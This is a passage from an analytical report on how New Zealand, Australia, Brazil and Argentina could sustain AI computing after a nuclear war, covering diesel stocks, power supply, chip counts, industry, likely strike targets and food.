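| Diesel onshore or in national waters | 31 days (8 November) | 34 days (31 October) |
| Emergency plan | phase 1 from 27 March | level 2 in May |
| Government reserve | 87.5 million litres of diesel | about 1 billion litres of diesel and jet fuel, planned |

The figure for Australia's diesel stocks comes from Xinhua's *Australia's diesel stocks rise to 34 days amid global supply disruptions* (2026). The Australian Government's *Fuel supply and security* describes the planned reserve and sets a target of 50 days of diesel and jet fuel.

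This was a mild test compared with a nuclear war. Both countries got through it by paying more, and Twomey and West expected New Zealand businesses to keep buying diesel while poorer countries in the region made harsher cuts. They also calculated that if a cargo were lost, its replacement would arrive 25 to 35 days late, most likely from India or the United States. If New Zealand lost two large diesel cargoes within 20 days, the stocks that count towards the legal minimum could fall to about 16 days' supply before replacements arrived. After a large nuclear war, there would probably be no replacements, and the United States would be unable to export diesel.

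The year did show that the government could count its fuel and write a detailed plan within weeks, which supports the view that New Zealand's institutions are capable. But officials had considered storing extra diesel in 2022, and the government did not pay for it until the crisis had begun. In October it extended the reserve only to August 2027, Xinhua reported in *New Zealand extends strategic diesel reserve to August 2027* (2026), after which the diesel will pass into ordinary commercial stocks.

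### What the country could prepare

Boyd and Wilson list dozens of possible measures and stress that they have not yet ranked or costed them. Some are mainly paperwork, such as repeating the 1987 study, rehearsing a total loss of fuel imports, and publishing the National Risk Register, which was classified when they wrote. They also suggest having engineers audit essential infrastructure for parts nobody in New Zealand could replace, and stockpiling the most important ones.

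Other measures would take years. Farm machinery could run on electricity or biodiesel from local crops, and more ships could carry goods along the coast. The country had only 555 electric trucks at the end of 2023, so electricity could not soon replace diesel. Boyd and Wilson also want an internet that keeps working inside New Zealand when the cables fail. They suggest closer cooperation with Australia, which has some of the industry that New Zealand lacks.

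Green's proposal is more bureaucratic and perhaps more realistic. He wants an independent unit of eight to ten people to spend three years studying the country's weaknesses and report directly to Parliament. A small permanent office in the prime minister's department would follow, which he proposes because of what happened to the second study in the 1980s.

Several of these measures would help an AI programme, though that is not their purpose. Spare parts for power stations would probably help AI more than spare AI chips would, at least until the country had enough of both to run a server for ten years. Apart from a stored set of open-weight models, the main AI-specific addition would be a few servers that local staff fully control.

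### What AI New Zealand could run, adapt or train

New Zealand uses AI much more than it builds it. The government's AI strategy, published in July 2025, focuses on persuading businesses to adopt AI and leaves developing large general models to other countries. The universities do have expertise, and the University of Waikato created Weka, a set of machine-learning tools that students around the world have used for decades. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north, has trained speech recognition for the Māori language. But no New Zealand organisation is known to have trained a frontier model.

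The number of AI chips in New Zealand is uncertain, but because the country has just over five million people, it probably has far fewer than the upper limit for the south of about 51,000 H100 equivalents in the 2025 records. The table adds two smaller stocks to the earlier example of 10,000 chips, again with Kimi K2 as the model.

| AI chips that still work | Copies of the model they could run | Time to train a similar model | Power needed |
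|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | too little memory | 0.15 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 125 | about 3 months | 1.5 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 1,250 | 9 days | 15 megawatts |

Even a hundred chips would be enough to run existing models, the first of the four levels. They could run twelve copies of a good model, which could serve hundreds of doctors, mechanics and farm advisers, though not the general public. If 9% of the chips failed each year, about 390 out of 1,000 would still work after ten years and 150 after twenty, enough for 18 copies. New Zealand could therefore plausibly run AI for a decade or two if the grid lasted that long. The experts' estimate of two years of trouble-free hydropower is a much tighter limit, and after that the power supply would depend on repairs.

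Adapting models also looks possible. Te Hiku Media's work shows that people in New Zealand can build a useful system for a small population without a giant data centre. The limit would be staff, because power stations, telephone exchanges and hospitals would need the same few hundred or few thousand engineers. A sensible government would probably adapt a model for repair work or cold-weather farming in the first few years, while it still had the engineers and most of the chips, and then keep using it without further changes.

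New Zealand could not realistically train a new frontier model. With 1,000 chips, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take about 79 years even if none of them failed. With 10,000, it would still take about eight years. A data centre of about 280 megawatts, which the developer Datagrid has proposed near Invercargill, close to the smelter, could change this. It could hold nearly 190,000 chips if each used as much power as those at Colossus. If it were built and filled before a war, New Zealand would have enough computing power to complete a frontier run within months, though it would still need people who had done one before. An empty building would not help, because New Zealand could not make the chips to fill it.

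## Australia

Australia has five times as many people as New Zealand and more heavy industry, as well as its own coal and gas and two oil refineries. Resilience studies rate it above every other country. Foreign AI companies are planning very large data centres there, though few exist yet. Its main weakness is its alliance with the United States, because the bases it hosts could draw a nuclear attack.

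### AI computing in late 2026

Australia had 1.6 gigawatts (GW) of working data centres at 163 sites at the end of September 2026, according to an industry count in Sean's *Australia Data Centre Pipeline* (2026). The count covers data centres of every kind, and most of them probably serve banks, shops, government departments and ordinary cloud customers, who need few AI chips.

| Stage | Capacity (GW) | Change over six months |
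|---|---|---|
| Operating | 1.6 | +0.1 |
| Under construction | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Committed | 5.2 | +2.1 |
| Earlier stages | 21.2 | +2.9 |

The operating data centres also run well below their limit. Oxford Economics' *Data Centres Energy Demand Outlook in Australia* (2026) puts their electricity use at 5.2 terawatt-hours for the year to June 2026, an average of about 0.6 GW.

In September NVIDIA (2026) announced that it and its Australian partners would build up to 2 GW of AI data centres by 2027. That looks too optimistic, because DC Byte's *Australian Data Centre Forecast Report*, the industry's first forecast this year, has total capacity reaching only 3.2 GW by 2030. Some companies' figures are also hard to reconcile with the national count. CDC, one of NVIDIA's partners, says it has 800 MW under construction, twice the national total in that count. Some of that capacity may be in New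 Zealand, or CDC may count sites where work has barely begun.

Few operators disclose how many AI chips they have. Firmus, an Australian company, said in October 2025 that it would have 54,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Melbourne and Tasmania by mid-2026, including 18,500 at one Melbourne site, Asianet Newsable reported. It is unclear how many are running. At about 2.5 H100 equivalents per chip, those 18,500 would equal about 46,000 H100s, close to the most that any southern country could have had according to the 2025 records. All 54,000 would equal about 135,000 H100s. Another company, Sharon AI, is deploying up to 68,000 Nvidia chips.

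The big American cloud companies have been in Australia for longer. Microsoft has 29 sites in three cloud regions (groups of data centres from which customers rent computing), according to *Global AI leaders bet on Australia’s success*, a page from Austrade, the government's trade agency. Amazon and Google each have regions in Sydney and Melbourne.

### The Western Downs campus

The Western Downs Digital Park, a planned campus about 250 kilometres west of Brisbane, would change Australia's position more than any other project. Its four buildings would hold 1.44 GW of computers. *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, signed lease papers for the first stage in September and hopes to start using it in 2027.

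Firmus planned 150 megawatts for its 54,000 chips. At that ratio, the campus could hold about 520,000 chips of the same type, or 1.3 million H100 equivalents. One building could hold about 130,000 chips, roughly what Oracle delivered to Stargate Abilene in the summer of 2026. A single finished building would therefore give Australia enough computing power to complete a 2026 frontier training run in about three months.

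The site is good for a country at war because it is far from any large city and close to fuel, although nobody chose it with war in mind. Kogan Creek, a power station in the same district, burns coal from a mine next door, and together with several nearby gas power stations it can generate about 2.4 GW. The campus could use up to 47 gigawatt-hours a day, according to MacroBusiness' *New QLD data centre precinct set to consume one-quarter of state's electricity* (2026). That is an average of just under 2 GW, so the local stations could in principle run the whole campus, if the state could spare their output.

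The campus may never be built. On 30 November Queensland paused its decision on the project until 2027, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027*. Nearly 600 public submissions had opposed the project or asked for a delay. The pause lasts 60 working days, while the state finishes rules for assessing how such projects affect power, water and local communities, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic首个澳洲数据中心遇阻* (2026). Anthropic and the developer say they are confident they can resolve the concerns.

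Other large projects are no further along and would not help in a war that started in 2026. The Australian company NEXTDC plans a campus at Eastern Creek in western Sydney, with OpenAI as the main customer and a first phase from late 2027. IREN plans 800 MW in South Australia. w.media's *Skylab upsizes South Australia data centre to 1.2GW* (2026) reports that Skylab raised its proposal in the state to 1.2 GW in December, with up to 840 MW of gas power. According to the United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney, internal emails show that Anthropic was interested in up to 5 GW in New South Wales, three times Australia's present capacity.

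### Engineers, models and who controls them

No reliable public count of Australia's AI researchers exists. The country has respected groups at the Australian Institute for Machine Learning in Adelaide, at Data61 (part of the national science agency) and at universities in Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra. Austrade advertises more than 160 research institutes, but that figure doesn't measure how many people could manage a large training run. No Australian organisation appears to have trained a frontier model.

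Australian companies adapt existing models. Heidi, which makes AI software for doctors, further trains Nvidia's open models on clinical material, and the software company Atlassian uses similar methods to improve its search tools. A government would need these skills at the second level of AI capacity.

The government launched a National AI Plan in late 2025 and has since signed its first agreement with an AI company, Anthropic, which will work with Australia's AI Safety Institute. w.media's *Anthropic reportedly seeks up to 1.4GW of Australian data centre capacity* reports that Anthropic has opened a Sydney office and advertised for staff to design and run data centres. A few dozen such staff could be very valuable after a war, because they would know how a frontier developer sets up its machines.

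Copies of some closed models are probably already in Australia. Amazon offers to process requests to certain Claude models entirely in its Sydney and Melbourne data centres, which requires having the weights there. An Australian government would face the same locked control planes and encryption keys as any other government, but it would have more alternatives than New Zealand's. Firmus, NEXTDC and Sharon AI are Australian companies with local managers. Two publicly funded supercomputers, Gadi in Canberra and Setonix in Perth, have far fewer AI chips than the commercial sites plan to install, but their operators can switch them on without a foreign company's permission.

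### Electricity without much sun

Coal and gas generated about 62% of Australia's electricity in 2024, according to government statistics. The table shows an estimate of how much of the supply would remain in a severe nuclear winter. Hydropower is reduced by 45%, the estimated fall in the world's rain and snow. The losses for solar and wind are only assumptions, and the estimate also assumes that fossil-fuel stations keep running.

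| Source | Share of electricity in 2024 | Assumed loss | Left (share of 2024 total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 45% | none | 45% |
| Gas | 17% | none | 17% |
| Solar | 19% | 60% | 8% |
| Wind | 12% | 30% | 8% |
| Hydro | 5% | 45% | 3% |
| Total | 98% | | 81% |

Australia would have about three-fifths of its normal electricity even if solar, wind and hydropower produced nothing. Its data centres use only about 2% of the normal supply.

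Victoria's coal stations look especially durable. In the Latrobe Valley, east of Melbourne, electric machines dig brown coal out of open pits and conveyor belts carry it to the boilers, so the fuel supply needs little diesel. The two Loy Yang stations there can generate more than 3 GW, twice the combined capacity of the country's data centres. Mines in New South Wales and Queensland depend more on diesel trucks and explosives. Gas should be plentiful at first, because Australia normally exports about three-quarters of what it produces, but Queensland's gas fields need constant drilling to maintain output.

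The advantage will shrink as the coal stations close. Their owners plan to shut Yallourn, also in the Latrobe Valley, in 2028 and the larger Loy Yang station in 2035. *Built to scale*, by the law firm Allens, reports that wind, solar and batteries held power prices down in the first half of 2026, which discourages investment in new generation. Investors therefore have little incentive to build replacements that would work in the dark. If war came in 2040, Australia would have far less power that doesn't depend on the weather.

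### Plenty of energy but little diesel

Australia produces more than three times the energy it uses, but it imports about four-fifths of its refined fuel, and coal can't run its trucks or tractors. The New Daily's *The safest place on Earth in a global catastrophe* (2026) quotes Jehn and colleagues' warning that even Australia depends on trade for fuel, medicine and fertiliser.

The diesel in stock at the end of October, enough for 34 days of normal use, would last longer after a nuclear war. Mining uses roughly a third of the country's diesel, mostly to dig up ore and coal for export, and most of that demand would disappear when the ships stopped. Without any mining demand, and with no other cuts, the stock would last about 51 days.

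The refineries in Brisbane and Geelong could make a bigger difference. If they kept supplying a fifth of normal diesel use and the government cut consumption to a quarter of normal, the stock would shrink each day by only a twentieth of a normal day's use and last almost two years. With the same cut, New Zealand's stock would run out in four and a half months.

Australia's refineries run mainly on imported crude. Much of the country's domestic oil is a light liquid from gas fields off the north-west coast. It yields little diesel, and tankers would have to carry it thousands of kilometres to the refineries. A government that wanted the refineries to keep running after a war would need to test them on local oil beforehand and secure some tankers.

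### What Australia could make or repair

Australia could make much of the heavy, simple equipment in a power grid or data centre. It has steelworks, aluminium smelters and copper refineries, and it mines the ore for all of them. Its factories make electrical cable, as well as lead-acid batteries that can replace the backup batteries in a data centre. Workshops that serve the mines can rebuild motors, pumps, pipes and cooling fans.

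Wilson Transformer Company in Melbourne makes large power transformers, which most southern states would have to import. Its factory could be one of Australia's most important assets after an electromagnetic pulse. It needs a special magnetic steel that Australia doesn't produce, so it could build only a limited number of transformers before its stock ran out. Workers could recover some of the steel from broken transformers.

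The electronics are much harder to make. Australia has no large-scale production of processors, memory, storage drives, network switches or the power semiconductors inside solar inverters and server power supplies. Large gas turbines also need imported blades, and the digital controls in modern power stations may be impossible to replace with local parts. Engineers could keep an old coal station running with simpler controls, probably at lower output and with more accidents.

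Australia's mines and smelters are much larger than the country needs. Once exports stopped, the government could use thousands of idle mechanics, electricians and heavy machines for repairs. New Zealand has nothing on this scale.

### Why an enemy might strike

Pine Gap, near Alice Springs in central Australia, is a ground station for American intelligence satellites and also relays signals from satellites that detect missile launches. *Hiding from the light* (Tanter, 2019) examines the 1997 Australian cabinet papers that approved this relay role. An enemy planning a nuclear attack on the United States would want to destroy such a station early to reduce the warning American leaders get.

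North West Cape, on the coast of Western Australia, has a transmitter that can reach submerged submarines. The United States also has equipment there for tracking satellites, according to the Nautilus Institute's *The Joint Facilities revisited* (2012). *Prepping for a China War* places both sites, along with Darwin and the air base at Tindal, in an arc of American military activity across northern Australia.

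HMAS Stirling, the AUKUS submarine base, is the only one of the three main sites close to a big city. It is on an island about 35 kilometres from the centre of Perth, a city of more than two million people. Under AUKUS, a 2021 security pact between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, up to four American nuclear-powered submarines and one British one will start operating from the base in 2027. Submarines are far easier to destroy in port than at sea, so an enemy would have a strong reason to strike quickly.

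In a top-secret 1980 assessment recounted in Pearls and Irritations' *Dangerous liaisons*, Australian officials judged that attacks on the joint facilities "would probably occur" if a nuclear war escalated. They expected the Soviet Union to treat North West Cape as an important target if the two sides were using submarines against each other's cities. They rated the danger to Pine Gap somewhat lower because it was not an integral part of an offensive nuclear system. Former defence minister Kim Beazley and former deputy secretary of defence Paul Dibb were less optimistic.

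Dibb later revised the order of targets. NT Independent's *Pine Gap a target for possible nuclear missile strike, defence strategist warns* (2022) reported that his 2022 paper for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute named Pine Gap as a possible priority for a missile strike. Declassified Australia's *THE MYTH OF A ‘JOINT’ PINE GAP* (2026) quotes him calling it "by far China’s most important and time-urgent nuclear target". The Pentagon expects China's arsenal to grow to more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, so China could use a few on Australia and still have nearly all of them left.

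Nobody has published a credible probability of a strike, and it would depend heavily on who was fighting. A war between India and Pakistan would give neither side a reason to bomb Australia. In a full nuclear war between the United States and China or Russia, an attack on at least one of the bases seems more likely than not. The Taipei Times reported that Boyd and Wilson also see the alliance as a major point against Australia and think New Zealand's nuclear-free status gives it some advantage.

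### Remote bases compared with Sydney and Melbourne

A strike on Pine Gap would kill people at the base and could spread fallout over Alice Springs, about 20 kilometres away. It would not directly damage the data centres in Sydney and Melbourne, each about 2,000 kilometres away, and North West Cape is even farther from them. The electromagnetic pulse from a weapon detonated high above Pine Gap is a greater danger to AI because it could reach both cities.

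A bomb on HMAS Stirling would be much worse than one on the remote bases. A 100-kiloton ground burst there could spread fallout across Perth's suburbs if the wind came from the south-west, though an explosion of that size would not flatten the city centre. Perth's grid is not connected to the eastern one, so damage to it would not cut power in Sydney. The federal government would still have to help a city of two million people on the other side of the continent while rationing fuel.

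An attack on Sydney and Melbourne would do the most harm to AI development in Australia. The two cities have about 40% of the country's population and most of its operating data centres. A 100-kiloton bomb over central Sydney would wreck buildings for several kilometres but probably leave the data centres at Eastern Creek, about 35 kilometres to the west, standing. The chips there might survive but have no power, cooling water or staff willing to come to work. Dibb has recalled that Australian planners once thought missiles from a single Soviet site could kill a million people in Sydney instantly and 750,000 more through radiation. After an attack on that scale, the government would have little reason to train AI models.

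An enemy has less military reason to hit the cities than the bases, but it might still attack them to stop Australia from helping the United States recover. A campus that trains frontier models for an American company could also become a target itself. Spreading compute across more places would reduce the risk. In March about 95% of planned capacity was in Sydney and Melbourne, according to the construction consultancy RLB. By the end of September their share was about 69%, because developers had proposed much more elsewhere. Most of that change comes from projects that may never be built, so in 2026 an attack on the two cities could still remove most of Australia's usable compute.

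### Refugees, skilled people and spare food

Australia could have enough food for tens of millions of newcomers if the wheat results are even roughly right, but housing them, transporting supplies and providing medical care would be harder. Net migration reached a record of more than 500,000 in the year to June 2023, and Australians complained about housing. Two million arrivals in the first year would be about four times as many, at a time when trucks had little fuel and hospitals were running out of medicine. The newcomers might also bring disease, and fear of them could lead voters to support a harsh government.

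The number of people who could reach Australia is very uncertain. Airlines would stop flying within days or weeks, and most people in the Northern Hemisphere have no access to a ship. Boats could come from Indonesia and Timor, a few hundred kilometres from the northern coast. They would land near Darwin, which has about 150,000 people and is about 3,000 kilometres by road from Adelaide. Bringing food there by road would use diesel that the government was trying to save.

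A few hundred chip engineers from Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore or the United States would help Australia develop AI more than a million other immigrants would, because they could fill the largest gap in its workforce. But most would want to bring their families, and a government that admitted engineers while turning away nurses and children would face bitter opposition.

Some skilled foreigners would already be in Australia. The country usually has more than half a million foreign students, many of them studying computing or engineering, and a war would leave most of them unable to go home. Training them to work in power stations and data centres would be much easier than finding experts in a ruined city and transporting them across the Pacific.

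The Snowy Mountains hydroelectric scheme is an encouraging precedent. Australia built it between 1949 and 1974 with about 100,000 workers, roughly two-thirds of whom were migrants, many of them displaced by the Second World War. But the project took 25 years, and Australia could buy foreign machinery throughout.

Australia could also trade food for chips. Japan and South Korea would be desperate for grain, and would need it more than the chips in any surviving warehouse, university or data centre. An Australian ship could carry wheat north and bring back servers, spare parts and engineers. This may be the only realistic way for Australia to add to its stock of AI chips in the first few years. It would require fuel, a usable port and somebody with the authority to make a deal. Demanding computers from starving people would also be ugly, and Australians might prefer to send the wheat as aid.

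### AI capacity after one, five and fifteen years

The table covers a case in which no bomb hits Sydney or Melbourne, the eastern grid keeps working, no new chips arrive and 9% of the remaining chips fail each year. It starts with three possible chip stocks, measured in H100 equivalents. The smallest is close to the 2025 limit for southern countries. The middle one is about what Firmus and Sharon AI would have if all their announced chips arrived and matched the GB300. The largest is what a finished Western Downs campus would hold. The figures in brackets show how long a run of 10²⁷ operations would take if it started then.

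| Stock when war starts | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 45,500 (23 months) | 31,200 (2.9 years) | 12,200 (10 years) |
| 300,000 | 273,000 (3.5 months) | 187,000 (5 months) | 73,000 (14 months) |
| 1.3 million | 1.18 million (25 days) | 811,000 (36 days) | 316,000 (3 months) |

Australia's stock in late 2026 is probably between the first two rows. The training times assume that engineers could connect all the chips at one site. That would be a big job for the middle stock because the companies have put, or plan to put, their chips in several places.

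In the first year, Australia could run existing models and adapt them. Even the smallest stock of chips would be enough to run thousands of copies of a model like Kimi K2. A frontier training run seems unlikely that early, whatever the hardware. The government would be rationing diesel, dealing with refugees and perhaps treating casualties from the bases, and it would benefit more from models that helped with repairs and farming than from a new frontier model.

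Five years after the war would be a better time to train a new model. Sunlight would be recovering, and more than 60% of the chips would still work. With the middle stock of chips, Australia could attempt a model on the 2026 scale if it had kept or recruited a few hundred experienced people. With the smallest stock, it would do better to train several models the size of Kimi K2. Each would take about three days of computing once the team had finished its experiments.

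After fifteen years, Australia could probably still run and adapt models. It could train frontier models only if it had started with a very large stock of chips or obtained more from abroad. If 20% of the chips failed each year instead of 9%, fewer than 2,000 of the original 50,000 would be left, still enough to run hundreds of copies of a useful model. Australia would almost certainly not be making AI chips by then. Its universities could have trained a new generation of engineers, but the larger Loy Yang station would be more than 50 years old, and every imported part in it would need a local replacement.

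## Brazil, Argentina and their neighbours

Brazil, Argentina, Chile, Paraguay and Uruguay have about 290 million people, roughly ten times as many as Australia. Brazil pumps and refines most of its own fuel and makes its own large transformers, while Argentina normally grows several times the food it needs. All five share a land mass, so trucks and power lines could still connect them after shipping stopped. But they are poorer than Australia and New Zealand, and most of them have had coups, debt crises or very high inflation within living memory. A severe nuclear winter could also leave tens of millions of Brazilians without food.

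### Brazil's data centres and supercomputers

Brazil has 49% of Latin America's data-centre capacity, as Sestrem reports in *Brasil domina 49% do mercado de data centers na América Latina* (2026). *Brazil's 38 GW AI Data Center Queue Is Not a Build-Out* (2026), an investors' newsletter from Nexithon Technologies, cites the property firm JLL's count of 706 MW in service in Brazil in August. In November the communications ministry, quoting an industry association in *Com avanço da IA, capacidade energética para data centers no Brasil* (2026), put contracted power at 1 GW across about 205 data centres. The ministry's figure includes cooling, and companies often contract for power before they use it, so the two counts may describe much the same buildings. Both are well below Australia's 1.6 GW.

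The growth figures are also inconsistent. A survey by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, described in Elias's *Capacidade de data centers em São Paulo cresce 91% em um ano* (2026), found that capacity around São Paulo rose by 91% in a year. JLL found an increase of only about 18% for the whole country between December and August.

Developers want to build far more. Machado da Costa reported in *Redata encontra fila de mais de 56 GW por energia* (2026) that they had asked for over 56 GW of grid power by the end of September, and that the state energy planning company was trying to separate the real projects from those that may never happen. The first grid round of 2026 awarded only about 7 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies, and a new transmission line takes about seven years, compared with two for a data centre. If war came in the next few years, most of these projects would still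 be unbuilt.

Nobody publishes the number of AI chips in Brazil. If AI chips used a tenth of JLL's 706 MW of data-centre capacity, and each needed 1.5 kilowatts as at Colossus, Brazil would have about 47,000, close to the upper limit for any southern country in the 2025 records. The tenth is only a guess, since most of these data centres, like Australia's, were not built for AI.

More is known about the supercomputers. The chip counts below are estimates, calculated by dividing a machine's peak speed by the speed of one of its chips. The estimate for Harpia assumes that its chips are like those in Santos Dumont.

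| Machine | Owner | Speed (petaflops) | Estimated H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpia | Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company | 56.6 | 1,200 |
| Santos Dumont | LNCC, a public research laboratory | 14.3 | 300 |
| Gaia and Gemini | Petrobras | 10.8 | 330 |

The speeds come from *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*, a blog's review of the TOP500 ranking, and from the ranking's own pages for LNCC and Petrobras. They are speeds for the high-precision arithmetic that scientists need, so they are only a rough guide to AI performance. The fastest machine in the ranking is China's LineShine, which TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists at 2,198 petaflops, about 39 times Harpia's speed.

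On the same assumptions as before, Harpia could train a model like Kimi K2 in a little over ten weeks. However, it belongs to the oil company Petrobras, which bought it from Lenovo with four other machines, and at least two of those are for seismic or other geophysical work. A wartime government could take over Harpia along with its engineers, who are among the few people in the Southern Hemisphere with experience of keeping thousands of processors running for months at a time.

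### A national AI plan that is running late

Brazil's 2024 national AI plan, the PBIA, has a budget of about R$23 billion over four years, much of it for helping companies use AI. In August 2026 President Lula announced a further package for computing, and newspapers gave different figures for its size. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA* (2026) reported R$2.5 billion, of which R$1 billion would buy a supercomputer and more than R$1.3 billion would go to advanced computing and chip development. Diário de Notícias' *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 milhões para desenvolver IA e supercomputador* put the total at R$2.2 billion and described a Brazilian cloud and a partnership with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek.

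Days earlier the Brazilian government had been planning to spend about R$2 billion on two supercomputers, one American and one Chinese, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026). Buying from both countries is a sensible precaution against losing either supplier. It would help less after a war that destroyed both suppliers, because engineers would have to maintain two incompatible sets of chips and software and could not easily use parts from one machine to repair the other.

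InfoMoney's *Brasil terá supercomputador entre os 10 maiores do mundo* (2026) reported that Brazil's government wants the new machine to rank among the world's ten largest. The budget looks too small for that. At Colossus's cost per chip, R$959 million (about €164 million) would buy around 5,000 chips. If they performed like those in Santos Dumont, they would reach about 240 petaflops, compared with 435 for the eighth-placed machine in the blog's review. Still, 5,000 chips could train a model like Kimi K2 in under three weeks.

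They will not arrive soon. On 29 October the foundation in charge of the purchase suspended it to rewrite the specifications, as Queiroz explains in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027* (2026). The supplier will probably not be chosen until 2027, and delivery can take up to 520 days, so the machine might not arrive until 2028 or even 2029. The revised rules give 20% of the score to production in Brazil and only 10% to price. But Queiroz points out that a supplier can earn the points for local production even if the main AI chips come from a foreign company.

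Brazil is stronger in AI researchers than in computing hardware. The University of São Paulo and the State University of Campinas both have strong AI groups, though no reliable national count of AI specialists seems to exist. Maritaca AI, a Campinas company, built its early Sabiá models by training existing foreign models further on Portuguese text, which took a few percent of the computing used to train the originals. The communications ministry is paying R$46.3 million for a platform to connect small data centres outside the big cities, which could help if São Paulo lost power or became too disorderly to work in.

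### Rivers, oil and transformers

Hydropower supplies about 56% of Brazil's electricity, so a drop in rainfall would reduce its supply more than Australia's. Wind supplies about 14%, solar and plant waste (mostly from sugarcane) about 9% each, and fossil fuels and nuclear power most of the rest. If hydropower, solar and wind fell by as much as in the Australian estimate, and sugarcane waste fell by two-thirds along with the crops, Brazil would have a little under 60% of its normal electricity in a severe nuclear winter, compared with 81% in Australia.

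The estimate for the rivers is the weakest part. Most of the big reservoirs are in the south-east and centre-west, where the rain comes mainly in summer with the South American monsoon, which would probably weaken. A southward shift of the tropical rain belt might make up for some of the lost rain. When full, the reservoirs hold enough water to generate about three to four months of the country's electricity, much more than New Zealand's lakes. Brazil also leaves many gas-fired power stations idle in wet years and could run them harder if it had the gas.

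Brazil has already rationed electricity on a large scale. In 2001, after poor rains and too little investment, the government told most households and companies to cut their use by about 20% and penalised those that didn't. The rationing lasted about nine months, and the country avoided rolling blackouts. A nuclear winter might require cuts twice as deep for several years. But the mines and smelters that produce for export would close, reducing demand, and even data centres drawing a constant 1 GW would use just over 1% of Brazil's normal output.

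Brazil is far better supplied with fuel than Australia or New Zealand. It produced nearly 4 million barrels of oil a day in 2025, well above its own needs, and its refineries make about three-quarters of the diesel it uses. Its farmers also grow soybeans for biodiesel and sugarcane for ethanol, though in a food shortage the country would want the soybeans for food. If Brazil cut its diesel use by only a quarter, it could do without imported diesel for as long as its oilfields and refineries kept working.

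That could be a few years or a few decades. Most of the oil comes from deep water off Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo, where floating platforms depend on imported valves, turbines and undersea equipment, and often on foreign specialists. Output would fall as the equipment failed. The older fields on land are easier to maintain but produce only a small fraction of the oil. The refineries have an unusual advantage in that a factory in Rio de Janeiro makes the catalyst they use to crack heavy oil into fuel.

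Brazil can also repair a power grid better than any other southern candidate. WEG, a company in the southern state of Santa Catarina, makes motors, generators and large transformers. Foreign companies make transformers and hydroelectric turbines near São Paulo. Aperam's steelworks in Minas Gerais makes the magnetic steel for transformer cores. After an electromagnetic pulse or a decade of ordinary breakdowns, Brazil could therefore keep building transformers when Australia had used up its imported steel.

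Brazil's electronics industry is much weaker. Factories in Manaus assemble phones, televisions and computers from imported parts. Zilia, a company near São Paulo, packages memory chips by cutting up finished silicon wafers from Asia and sealing the pieces in cases that fit on a circuit board. Ceitec's old chip factory in Porto Alegre is meant to start making power semiconductors, which would do more to keep data centres running than outdated processors.

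### Feeding Argentina without much sun

The most detailed plan for a nuclear winter in South America covers Argentina. Ulloa Ruiz, Torres Celis and colleagues (2024), in *Soluciones alimentarias resilientes para evitar la hambruna masiva durante un invierno nuclear*, modelled how the country could feed itself after a nuclear war released 150 Tg of soot. They work for the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-speaking policy group, and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies emergency food. They compared only Spanish-speaking countries, which excluded Brazil, on food production, supply chains, political stability and government effectiveness. They identified Argentina, Uruguay and Chile as priorities and chose Argentina because it could produce the most food.

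ALLFED's model of a national food system was run with the crop losses from the 2022 famine study. The model calculates month by month how to use stored food, crops and animals so that as few people as possible starve.

If Argentina shared out its stored food fairly but otherwise changed little, each person would get about 1,500 kilocalories a day, enough to meet the needs of 71% of the population. The famine study's figure of 1.2 million Argentines without food is more optimistic. The remedy in both studies is to feed less maize and soybean to animals and turn less of it into fuel.

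With that change and others, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues find that production rises to between 7,800 and 14,000 kilocalories per person per day. The cheaper measures include moving hardier crops to new areas, growing seaweed and turning paper mills into sugar factories. To reach the top of the range, Argentina would have to cover all its irrigated land with greenhouses and expand its cropland from 37 to 72 million hectares in three years.

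The top figure is hard to believe. Doubling the cropland would take huge amounts of diesel, seed and machinery in the coldest years, and the greenhouse plan would need a vast supply of plastic sheeting. Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues leave damage to industry for future work, although a lack of spare parts might stop the tractors. They also warn that each province has its own constitution and laws, which would slow a national response. The lower figure is more credible because most of it comes from food that Argentina would grow anyway.

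The government has no such plan of its own. The foreword to an earlier ORCG report, *Food Security in Argentina*, acknowledges that the national disaster plan doesn't cover a sudden loss of sunlight, and invites the group to join an official advisory council. The two organisations also covered the wider region in a policy brief, *Resiliencia agrícola en América Latina*.

### Argentina's gas, reactors and proposed data centres

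Gas supplies about half of Argentina's electricity. On the same assumptions as for Brazil, the country would keep a little over 80% of its normal supply in a severe nuclear winter, about the same as Australia. Much of the gas comes from Vaca Muerta, a huge shale formation in the Patagonian province of Neuquén. Shale wells lose most of their output within a few years, so companies must keep drilling new ones. Argentina makes the steel pipe for the wells, but it imports many of the high-pressure pumps and most of the electronics.

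Argentina also has three nuclear power reactors, which supply about 7% of its electricity. They run on natural or very slightly enriched uranium, so the country doesn't need a large enrichment plant. A local company makes the fuel assemblies, but Argentina imports the uranium because its mines closed in the 1990s. Argentina's engineers may matter more than its reactors. INVAP, a state-owned company in Bariloche, designed the research reactor that Australia uses in Sydney, and it also builds satellites and radars. Its staff are used to designing control systems instead of buying them, and power stations would need that skill after the original manufacturers had gone.

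Argentina has almost no large-scale computing. Its data centres are small and mostly in Buenos Aires, as Miller reported for Reuters in September 2026. The weather service runs Clementina XXI, a supercomputer with about 300 Intel accelerators. Investors have proposed much bigger sites, mainly in Patagonia, where the air is cold and the wind is strong.

| Proposal | Place | First stage | Full size | Status in September 2026 |
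|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Argentina (Sur Energy and OpenAI) | Patagonia, site not chosen | 100 MW | 500 MW | letter of intent |
| Pampa Energía | Neuquén | 20–40 MW | 500 MW | looking for customers |
| FlexDomes | Neuquén | 120 MW | not stated | looking for investors |
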